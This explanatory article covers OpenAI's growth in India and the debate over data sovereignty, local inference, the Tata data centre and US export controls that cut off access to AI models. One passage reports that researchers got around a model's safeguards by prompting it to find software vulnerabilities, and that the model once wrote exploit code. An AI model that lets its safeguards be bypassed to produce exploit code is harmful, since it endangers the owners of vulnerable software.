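# OpenAI in India and the debate over data sovereignty and dependence on foreign AI

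## OpenAI's presence in India and what is in dispute

OpenAI is the US company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions, writes and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI says India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. It sells subscriptions and advertising there, supplies its AI models to Indian businesses and cooperates with the Indian government, which also subsidises Indian companies to build their own models. Indians disagree about whether such heavy use of a foreign product benefits or weakens the country. Supporters of partnership point to what people and firms can do with the best models available. Critics say India sends its data abroad, relies on US companies for AI and could lose access if the US government ordered it.

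### OpenAI's growth in India

In April 2024 OpenAI hired its first employee in India, Pragya Misra, to head public policy. She had previously worked for Truecaller and Meta. Fortune (2024) linked the appointment to OpenAI's efforts to win favourable rules in a country whose regulators try to protect local firms. In August 2025 the company launched ChatGPT Go first in India, a subscription with higher limits than the free service, for ₹399 (less than $5) a month. On 22 August it announced plans for its first Indian office, in New Delhi, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the number of ChatGPT users in India had grown fourfold in a year.

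OpenAI soon made the new plan, Go, free for twelve months for anyone in India who signed up from 4 November 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) treated the offer as a bid for a market of 1.4 billion people, while Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it would help more Indians benefit from advanced AI. New subscribers had to enter a payment method at the start, and The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025) warned that the subscription would renew automatically after the free year unless the user turned renewal off. OpenAI also kept the right to end the promotion at any time, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025).

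The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, and the rest end a year after each user signed up. Subscribers who don't cancel then pay ₹399 a month. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes reports that some users were offered three months at ₹99 a month, but only after they had begun to cancel. OpenAI has not said whether this was a test or a deliberate attempt to keep customers. In August 2026, it had already announced another source of income from the same users, advertisements for adults in India on both the free service and Go.

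OpenAI expanded its organisation in India as its audience there grew. In June 2026 it appointed Prabhjeet Singh, then president of Uber India and South Asia, as its first managing director for India. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* that his role covers consumer growth, business customers, partnerships, dealings with regulators and operations. Singh had started the job by the end of August. By October OpenAI had offices in Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru, and Vijaye Raji, its chief technology officer of applications, told Business Standard in *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products* (2026) that it was considering a distinct version of its products for India. This version would prioritise voice, work on poor connections and suit Android phones.

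OpenAI has released three figures about its Indian audience in 2026 that measure different things. In February, OpenAI (2026) said that India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. In October, Raji said that twice as many people in India were using ChatGPT as a year earlier. In an interview published on 3 November, Singh said that India ranked first in weekly users and that its audience had doubled since January. He gave no total, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) pointed out that the doubling cannot be converted into a headcount because he did not give the January figure either.

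All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and they are a weak measure of dependence. A weekly user could be a student who asks one question a week or an engineer who works with ChatGPT all day. Singh's interview appeared the day before the first free subscriptions expired, so it was too early to tell what share of users would pay. He called converting users into subscribers a challenge and did not say how many Indians pay now. Neither executive said how many Indian businesses have products that would stop working without OpenAI, which would be a better measure of the country's exposure.

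### How people get access to a model

The dispute involves a few technical terms. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many applications. Its maker trains it by running huge quantities of text, and often sound and images, through specialised chips. The chips adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts such material well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. Each time somebody asks a question, a computer uses the parameters to calculate an answer. After the training of a version ends, inference continues for as long as people use it.

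Most businesses reach OpenAI's models through an *API*, or application programming interface, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Raji's example was JioHotstar, an Indian streaming service that uses voice-based AI to answer viewers' questions about particular overs in a cricket match. In such an arrangement, the streaming company builds the application. The AI company keeps the model, handles the requests, sets the price, decides when to retire a version, and can close the account.

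The maker of an *open-weight model*, by contrast, publishes the model's parameters, and anyone may download them and run the model on their own computers. The downloaded copy keeps working whatever the maker later decides. However, its owner needs chips and engineers to run it, and gets no improvements unless the maker publishes a new version or the owner trains the model further.

### The IndiaAI Mission

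India's government wants the country to develop its own AI as well as use models built elsewhere. In March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion) over five years. PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a paper from the government's press office, lists seven parts of the programme: computing, applications, shared datasets, foundation models, training for students and researchers, finance for startups, and safety.

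Computing takes the largest share. The Mission set out to provide 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and reached more than 38,000. Companies supply the chips, and startups and researchers rent them at a subsidised ₹65 an hour, nearly a third of the average cost worldwide according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). By July 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That equals only about ten days of continuous use of all 38,000 chips.

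For its foundation models the Mission received more than 500 proposals and at first chose 12 builders:

- Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI
- Avaatar AI, Zenteiq, Gen Loop and Intellihealth
- Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab
- BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay

By July 2026 the list had grown to 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones. The resulting models include two from Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and a speech-to-speech model from Gnani. More followed in November, including the Chariot-1 models, which IANS reported on the 26th in *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

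Some people who want a stronger Indian AI industry dislike this design. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution that puts computing subsidies at over 40% of the budget. Sahdev argues that the government should not subsidise computing, because its price falls every year without India's help and a GPU is close to scrap after about eight years. He thinks the money should go into data instead, because India's real advantage is the variety of its languages. This argument is persuasive if the obstacle is price, but weaker if an exporting country refuses to sell India chips, since lower prices would not help then. Chips already in India would offer some protection against such a refusal until they age.

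OpenAI has been a partner of the Mission, though not one of its model builders, since 5 June 2025, when the two signed a memorandum of understanding and launched OpenAI Academy India. According to Business Today (2025), OpenAI agreed to support the training of one million teachers in the use of generative AI, hold hackathons in seven states, put learning material on the government's platform for civil servants, and offer up to $100,000 in API credits to 50 Mission-approved startups or fellows. The company later presented its New Delhi office as a sign of support for the Mission, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, welcomed the partnership.

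The Mission therefore funds Indian alternatives to OpenAI's models while also helping young Indian companies build on OpenAI's. The two aims can coexist, since the Mission funds applications as well as models. But startups that begin on free OpenAI credits have a reason to stay with OpenAI when the credits run out, so the partnership may make the Indian models harder to sell.

### Where India depends on foreign suppliers

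Public TV reported that Vaishnaw divided AI into five layers at the World Economic Forum in January 2026: applications, models, chips, data centres and energy. Each layer needs the ones beneath it. The table starts with energy, the bottom layer. Its figures for India come from PIB, and much of its information on foreign suppliers comes from a June 2026 Business Today article.

| Layer | What India has | Dependence on foreigners |
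|---|---|---|
| Energy | Non-fossil sources made up half of installed generating capacity by June 2025 | Low: power plants in India supply the electricity |
| Chips | A ₹76,000 crore semiconductor programme, with ten approved projects by December 2025 | High: Nvidia supplies most of the Mission's processors, and AMD and Intel supply others |
| Data centres | 3% of the world's capacity, against nearly 20% of the world's data | Partial: the sites are in India, but Google is investing $15 billion in one and Amazon $8.3 billion in another |
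| Models | Models from Sarvam, BharatGen and other builders that the Mission supports | High at the frontier, where US companies lead |
| Applications | A large startup sector and big consumer services | Indirect: Indian firms own the applications, but many rely on foreign models |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace, and dependence on foreign chips extends to the layers built on them. Sarvam's leading models are Indian, but the company trained them on thousands of imported Nvidia H100 chips, using two Nvidia software frameworks, Megatron-LM and NeMo. The minister's list has no separate entry for this kind of software. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told Business Today that once a team has built deeply around such tools, switching becomes "slow, costly and operationally risky". He did not conclude that Sarvam had made a mistake, and said countries usually begin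 to acquire a technology by using the most mature tools available.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about OpenAI in India often speak of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run or govern without another country's permission, but they differ on how much of this they require. OpenAI uses the word "sovereign" for its plans with the Tata Group to run its models in an Indian data centre. The term covers at least three questions, and answering one may not settle the others. A US model in a Mumbai data centre could keep every request inside India, but a US order could still end the service. A foreign open-weight model on Indian machines would keep working after such an order, but it would not be Indian-built. An Indian company could own its model outright and still need imported chips to train the next one.

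Data sovereignty is a country's power to decide by its own law how others store, use and disclose data about its people and institutions. Data residency is a narrower term for a provider's commitment to store a customer's data in a given country. OpenAI and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, offer computing capacity in India, while critics speak of digital colonialism, in which India supplies raw data to foreign firms and buys back the finished product.

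Whether a foreign government or company can withdraw access to AI models became a practical question in June 2026, when the United States restricted foreigners' use of two models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called the restrictions a wake-up call for India. Pareekh Jain of EIIRTrend sees losing access to future chips and models as the main danger, and Gogia wants fallback options for critical systems.

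**Should India build its own foundation models?** Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT company Infosys, wants India to lead in applying AI and leave the largest models to others. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam considers sovereign AI a necessity, and Vaishnaw's ministry is paying for Indian models.

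## Data sovereignty, data centres and the "digital colony" argument

Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian model builder Sarvam AI, thinks India should worry about being ChatGPT's largest user. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he told the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026. He said India was a colony a hundred years ago, exporting cotton and importing cloth, and could now become a digital colony. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) gives the fullest account of the speech. Raghavan had given the same warning in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026).

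His argument has four premises:

1. When Indians put questions to a foreign AI system, their data leaves the country.
2. Foreign companies train their models on that data, and the better models attract more use.
3. The profits and expertise build up abroad.
4. India then pays for models that its own data helped to improve.

Raghavan stated the first two outright, and the other two follow from his comparison with cloth. He concludes that India should build its own models instead of renting them. He has a commercial interest in this, since Sarvam sells such models. On the day of the speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs its own and foreign models on chips in India, so he does not seem to object to every use of a foreign model.

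### Do Indian conversations improve foreign models?

The first premise holds for most ordinary users. OpenAI lets only some customers choose where it stores their data: those using its API, ChatGPT Enterprise (for large organisations) or ChatGPT Edu (for universities). It does not offer this choice to people with free accounts or ChatGPT Go subscriptions.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the type of account. On personal accounts, free or paid, OpenAI may train its models on conversations unless the user switches this off in the settings. By contrast, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, according to its developer guide, *Your data*. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) makes the same commitment for ChatGPT's business plans.

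Raghavan's description therefore fits consumers better than companies. If an Indian bank uses the API, OpenAI does not by default train its models on the bank's loan files. But these are OpenAI's own commitments, and a customer would find it hard to check them from outside. OpenAI also collects usage statistics from businesses, which can help it improve its products without training on their documents.

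In the reported speech, Raghavan did not estimate how much Indian conversations improve foreign models, so it is unclear whether India's contribution is large or marginal. Conversations in Indian languages are probably more useful to a developer than the same number in English, because models are trained on less text in those languages.

### Where the comparison with cotton fails

Unlike the cotton that India shipped to British mills, data can be copied abroad and still remain in India. A farmer who asks ChatGPT about a crop disease still has his question and could put it to an Indian model too. He also gets an answer, often for free, while OpenAI pays for the computing. Some of the gains stay in India as well, because an Indian company that builds a profitable application on a foreign model keeps part of the profit.

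India also has political powers that it lacked as a colony. In June 2020 the government blocked TikTok, WeChat and other Chinese-owned apps, partly out of concern about how their owners might use Indians' data. It could restrict ChatGPT too, although banning it would not give India a replacement.

Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. When someone takes a question to ChatGPT, OpenAI gets a chance to learn what Indians ask and where its answers fail. Indian companies such as Sarvam miss that chance because they cannot see the conversations OpenAI holds. The colonial comparison also fits imported cloth better than exported cotton. Indian weavers lost customers to imported cloth, and Indian model builders now have to find paying customers while OpenAI gives away a year's subscription.

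If this is the real loss, a law requiring OpenAI to keep its data in India would not repair it. In *Sovereign data strategies*, Jyoti Panday of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech makes a similar point about data laws in general. Panday writes that storing data inside a country does not make it easier for local firms to access, and that the cost of local storage and processing falls hardest on small and medium-sized companies. Sarvam would gain more from Indians using its products than from OpenAI moving its servers to Mumbai.

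### A bank's document and four kinds of control

Arguments about data sovereignty often mix up where a provider stores data, where the model runs, which countries' laws apply to the provider, and who owns the model. Suppose a bank in Mumbai wants to use OpenAI's software to summarise a loan application containing the customer's name, income and debts.

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI announced that customers of its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu could store their data in India, Japan, Singapore or South Korea, according to ICAI's *OpenAI Introduces Data Residency in India Amidst Evolving Data Protection Landscape*. Aadya Misra of the law firm Spice Route Legal said this would let financial institutions use AI in payment processing and still comply with local storage rules. But the models stayed on foreign servers, according to Vision IAS's *What OpenAI’s Local Data Residency Means for India*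 (2025). A loan application stored in India could therefore still be sent abroad each time a bank asked the model about it.

This was still the case in November 2025, when OpenAI extended data residency to more countries. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that the offer covered only stored data, and that OpenAI guaranteed in-country inference only in the United States.

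*Local inference*, which means running a model on computers inside the country, became available for OpenAI's models in India in August 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on its Bedrock service. Bedrock sends requests only to Indian sites such as those in Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). By the start of 2025, Google already let Indian organisations store data and run its Gemini 1.5 Flash model locally.

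OpenAI began local inference on its own API on 12 November 2026. Nitin Bawankule, its head of enterprise for India, said some businesses had held back from using AI for important work because they needed the processing to happen in the country. OpenAI mentioned financial companies in particular, as Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026) reported. The offer has several limits:

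- It covers one model, GPT-6 Luna, and leaves out the more capable GPT-6 Astra. For two other recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI offers data residency only in the United States and Europe.
- Customers need OpenAI's approval for Zero Data Retention, a setting under which OpenAI keeps their content out of the logs it uses to detect abuse. They must also sign an amendment to their contract.
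- The model accepts text, and images with further approval, and returns only text. Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026) adds that the tools OpenAI hosts alongside its models are unavailable.
- OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing of models released since 5 March 2026.
- It applies to the API, so ChatGPT itself gets no such guarantee in India.

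Our bank could meet these conditions by using its own software to extract the text of the loan application and sending that text to OpenAI's Indian address. GPT-6 Luna would then write the summary on a computer in India. Account details, billing records and usage statistics could still leave the country, because OpenAI's residency terms do not cover them.

The result would be different if a loan officer uploaded the same file to ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI would store the file in India, but in October 2026 it guaranteed local inference for ChatGPT only in Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Even there, the software that extracts text from an uploaded PDF may run outside the region, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. A bank that wants to keep the whole process in India has to check where each step runs.

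OpenAI normally keeps API requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Under the stricter Zero Data Retention setting, it keeps almost nothing, so there is little data to store in India or anywhere else. However, a temporary cache may hold encrypted traces of a request for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material. It can also withdraw the setting for particular models and customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

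### Indian and US law

India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, does not generally require personal data to stay in the country. It permits transfers abroad unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination country. The Act also leaves stricter rules for particular industries in force. These include the Reserve Bank of India's requirement, introduced in 2018, that payment data be stored in India.

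The rules implementing the Act give the government two further powers, which Panday described in January 2025, when the rules were still a draft. The government can designate some organisations as "significant data fiduciaries", based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the data they hold, and forbid them to send specified kinds of personal data out of India. It can also set conditions that a company must meet before it gives personal data to a foreign state. The final rules of November 2025 kept both powers. How much they restrict OpenAI depends on which data and organisations the government chooses.

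Running a model in India does not guarantee that the bank has complied with these requirements. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* makes this point about Amazon's service, and it applies equally to OpenAI's. The bank still needs a lawful reason to process the application and remains responsible to the customer for what its supplier does.

OpenAI is also subject to US law because it is a US company. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, during a dispute over whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it kept in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider that receives a valid US order must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored outside the United States. US officials still normally need a warrant from a judge to read the content of messages. The Act applies to companies that offer communication, storage or computer processing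 to the public, which OpenAI seems to do through its API.

Moving the loan application to Mumbai therefore does not put it beyond the reach of a US court. OpenAI could receive conflicting orders if a US judge demanded data that India's government had told it not to give to a foreign state. The CLOUD Act's procedure for contesting such demands covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have.

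Technical measures can protect the bank better than the server's location can. OpenAI cannot hand over a document that it has not kept, so Zero Data Retention greatly reduces what a later order could obtain. Customers can also encrypt stored content with their own keys, but OpenAI requires them to keep the keys, or copies of them, in a service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are also US companies. A newer approach, Private Inference, keeps requests encrypted except inside isolated hardware that OpenAI says it cannot see into. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of customers in November 2026. If it works as described, Private Inference would protect data from a US demand better than any choice of country for the server.

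None of these measures changes who owns the model. The bank would avoid relying on an outside provider only if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. The table compares the bank's options.

| The bank's choice | Place of storage | Where the model runs | Law that reaches the provider | Owner of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise with Indian data residency | India | No guarantee of India | Indian and US | OpenAI |
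| OpenAI's API with local inference | India, though OpenAI keeps very little | India | Indian and US | OpenAI |
| An open-weight model on the bank's computers | The bank | The bank | No outside provider; Indian law governs the bank | The maker, but the bank has its own copy |

### The Tata data centre

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company. The contract begins with 100 megawatts of capacity and could grow to 1 gigawatt. OpenAI said the site would let its most advanced models run in India, with shorter delays and enough security for government work. Nine months later, OpenAI's own API offered local inference only on GPT-6 Luna, so the company's most advanced models were not yet available that way.

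The agreement makes Tata OpenAI's customer as well as its landlord. The group plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS, and TCS intends to standardise its software development on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI also promised professional certifications and more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences for Indian institutions. Tata earns money from the data centre and its employees learn to use advanced tools, but more of the group's work comes to depend on OpenAI.

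HyperVault is part of a much larger boom. In *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report, Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon of the US research firm Rhodium Group write that companies committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres in a year, and that operating capacity should at least triple within three years. They attribute the boom to a 20-year tax holiday, state subsidies and low building costs. Yet they find that Indian customers leave much of the country's existing AI computing capacity unused, even at subsidised prices, and they expect the new data centres mainly to serve customers abroad.

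An Indian official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government therefore plans to encourage the companies that supply GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission to sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates until Indian demand grows. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to startups and researchers as they apply. This shifts the risk of low demand from the suppliers to the government.

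These findings complicate the digital colony argument. If Indian developers are not using all the chips already available to them, another data centre will not by itself produce more Indian models. Demand may catch up with supply, and some developers may need newer chips or larger clusters than the Mission can offer. But for now, a general shortage of computing power does not explain why Indians use so much foreign AI.

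India uses its tax holiday to compete for data centres that serve customers abroad. The holiday runs until 2047 and applies to foreign companies that sell cloud services to customers around the world from data centres in India, according to the magazine Open. Where an Indian company provides the data centre to a related foreign firm, the government also offers a "safe harbour", under which tax officials accept a profit of 15% on costs without dispute.

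Data centres usually employ fewer people than factories. Rhodium Group says the states have based their incentives on promises of jobs that data centres cannot keep. Google and the Adani Group plan a large data centre in Visakhapatnam. Official documents forecast 1,725 permanent and 200 temporary jobs there once it operates, writes Sharmila Chavaly, a former finance ministry official, in *Why Aren’t the Data Centres Paying Us?* (2026). She adds that industry data suggests a large data centre may need only 30 to 60 permanent staff on site. Even under the official forecast, Google's planned $15 billion investment works out at nearly $8 million per operating job. States offer cheap land, exemptions from stamp duty and a subsidy of ₹1 per unit of electricity for 20 years.

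These jobs figures are for Google's project, and Tata's could differ. OpenAI's announcement did not include a jobs figure for HyperVault. Rhodium Group expects local opposition to grow if residents see their land, water and power serving customers overseas. It thinks state governments are more likely than the central government to withdraw incentives.

HyperVault can provide Indian customers with local storage and inference, provided that OpenAI offers both for the models they want. It also gives Indian authorities some direct power, because Tata is an Indian company and they can inspect its buildings or give it orders. But OpenAI still owns the models and remains subject to US law. When the capacity serves a company in London or New York, the machines hold foreign data, so India does not even gain local storage of its own data.

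India may still gain bargaining power by hosting that capacity. The United States needs more computing than it can build at home, and Rhodium Group expects New Delhi to ask for reliable access to frontier models in return.

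## The risk that access is cut off

Running a US model on servers in India does not prevent a cut-off, because the US supplier still controls the model. Critics worry most about a stoppage ordered by the US government. Indian companies and public bodies rely on US models, which Washington can restrict and may restrict for reasons that have nothing to do with India. An institution that loses its model cannot quickly replace it, because it has to test the substitute, adapt its software and sometimes satisfy a regulator again.

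In the Economic Times of 22 June 2026, Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi of India's Institute for Competitiveness argued that US AI companies must obey their own government, which will put foreign customers second. They didn't accuse the companies of being unreliable. India's size as a market doesn't change this, they wrote, because "being a customer is not the same as having control". Their argument doesn't depend on US hostility towards India, so good relations between the two governments only partly answer it.

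### Nayara Energy

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and Teams messaging for the Indian refiner Nayara Energy and restricted the company's access to its own data. Microsoft did this after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara's refinery on 18 July, as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. According to S&P Global, Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations.

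Nayara sued for breach of contract in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing. According to Rediff (2025), the court recorded that the restoration settled the immediate grievance, told Microsoft to address any further concerns and left Nayara free to return to court. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but the case ended without a ruling on whether Microsoft had the right to stop the services. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the EU.

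Business Today later cited the case alongside the US restrictions of June 2026 as evidence of the same weakness. But the US government did not order the Nayara cut-off, and Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of European rules. The case therefore supports the broader worry that a multinational supplier may apply a foreign law that India has not adopted, and may apply it more strictly than it has to.

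It also suggests that Indian courts can help when the supplier has a choice. Microsoft restored the services within two days of the court's notice. A US company under a US export order would be much less free to comply, because obeying a judge in Delhi could mean breaking US law.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees.

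The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, though Anthropic had an interest in playing down the researchers' finding. By both sides' accounts, the dispute was about a safeguard in a US product and did not involve India.

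The order was an export control, a rule that obliges a company to obtain a government licence before it supplies a technology to foreigners. It took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs such a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that the letter cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
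- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The law firm considers this use of the provisions novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

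The department treated remote use of a model through an API as an export, which is the change that matters most for Indian businesses. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over such access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. If the new interpretation stands, the government could use it to restrict Indian access to any US model offered over the internet, including OpenAI's.

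An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's powers. The order has since been lifted, which may leave the court with little to decide. The government has therefore shown that it can restrict a model in practice, but its legal right to do so remains uncertain. That uncertainty did not help users in June, because Anthropic complied at once.

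Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

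On 26 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order, allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

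### When India got access to Mythos

Indian news reports in July disagreed about whether the US had lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5. Telangana Today's *Anthropic brings back Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* (2026) reported the return of both models, but Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) said the restrictions on Mythos 5 remained.

According to Anthropic, the US government had lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. But Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, and was still working with the government on access for others in the US and abroad. India could therefore use Fable 5 in July but not Mythos 5, even though the formal order was no longer in force.

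On 2 June Anthropic had extended an older model, Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A few were Indian, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, though Anthropic did not name them. They still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some early users kept access to the Preview during the shutdown, but it is unclear whether any Indian organisation did.

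The Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, waited much longer. On 3 November, nearly five months after the release of Mythos 5, IT ministry sources said the agency had gained access to Mythos, without specifying the version. They planned to test it slowly so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The US government was not solely responsible for India's wait, since Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations from the start.

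### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

In the same month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the offices asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

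OpenAI released the three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies on 26 June. It said it had shared the companies' names with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had approved them. The request was not based on an export order. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to offer the government their most advanced models before release, but officials had not yet worked out the details.

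OpenAI cooperated but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman posted that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The company called the restriction a short-term step and aimed for a broad release within weeks. By August AWS was running Terra and Luna, but not the more powerful Sol, in Indian data centres.

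No Indian product stopped working because of the GPT-5.6 restrictions, since none yet depended on the model. A late release can still harm a company, which may lose business to US competitors that got the model weeks earlier. A backup model, possibly an older one, may be enough to keep products running after a withdrawal, but it does not help with this delay.

Companies as well as governments can delay access to a model. In August OpenAI postponed its next big model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 with fewer restrictions on security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, this version answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in OpenAI's tests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. An Indian bank with the ordinary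 version could therefore do far less with GPT-5.6 to test its own defences than a vetted defender could.

With GPT-6, OpenAI API customers who must keep their processing in India have to use Luna instead of the more capable Astra. This limit did not require a US government ban.

### India's response

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, raised the matter in late June while in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and semiconductor supply chains. He said that if India was to use US models, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He reported that the Americans had explained how, in future, "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

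ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, on "a gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models". Helberg described India as a trusted partner, but he did not say that the United States would never interrupt its access. That assurance appears publicly only in Krishnan's summary, and India would struggle to enforce it.

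While waiting for access to Mythos, CERT-In set up what officials called a "war room" to test important software with other models. Krishnan said these were around 60–70% as capable as Mythos. He did not say how officials had measured this, and news reports interpreted the figure differently. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) describes it as the share of the testing exercise that existing models can handle. Under either interpretation, the figure is a poor measure of the remaining danger, because the flaws that only Mythos can find may be the most serious. Krishnan also did not name the substitutes in his reported remarks. If they are American, another US order could cut off access to them too.

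The government kept dealing with US suppliers. In July its press office denied a report that the IT ministry had told other ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic, calling it fake. Krishnan was still negotiating for Mythos. On 13 July he described US export restrictions as a hurdle, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), although the order on the model had ended two weeks earlier.

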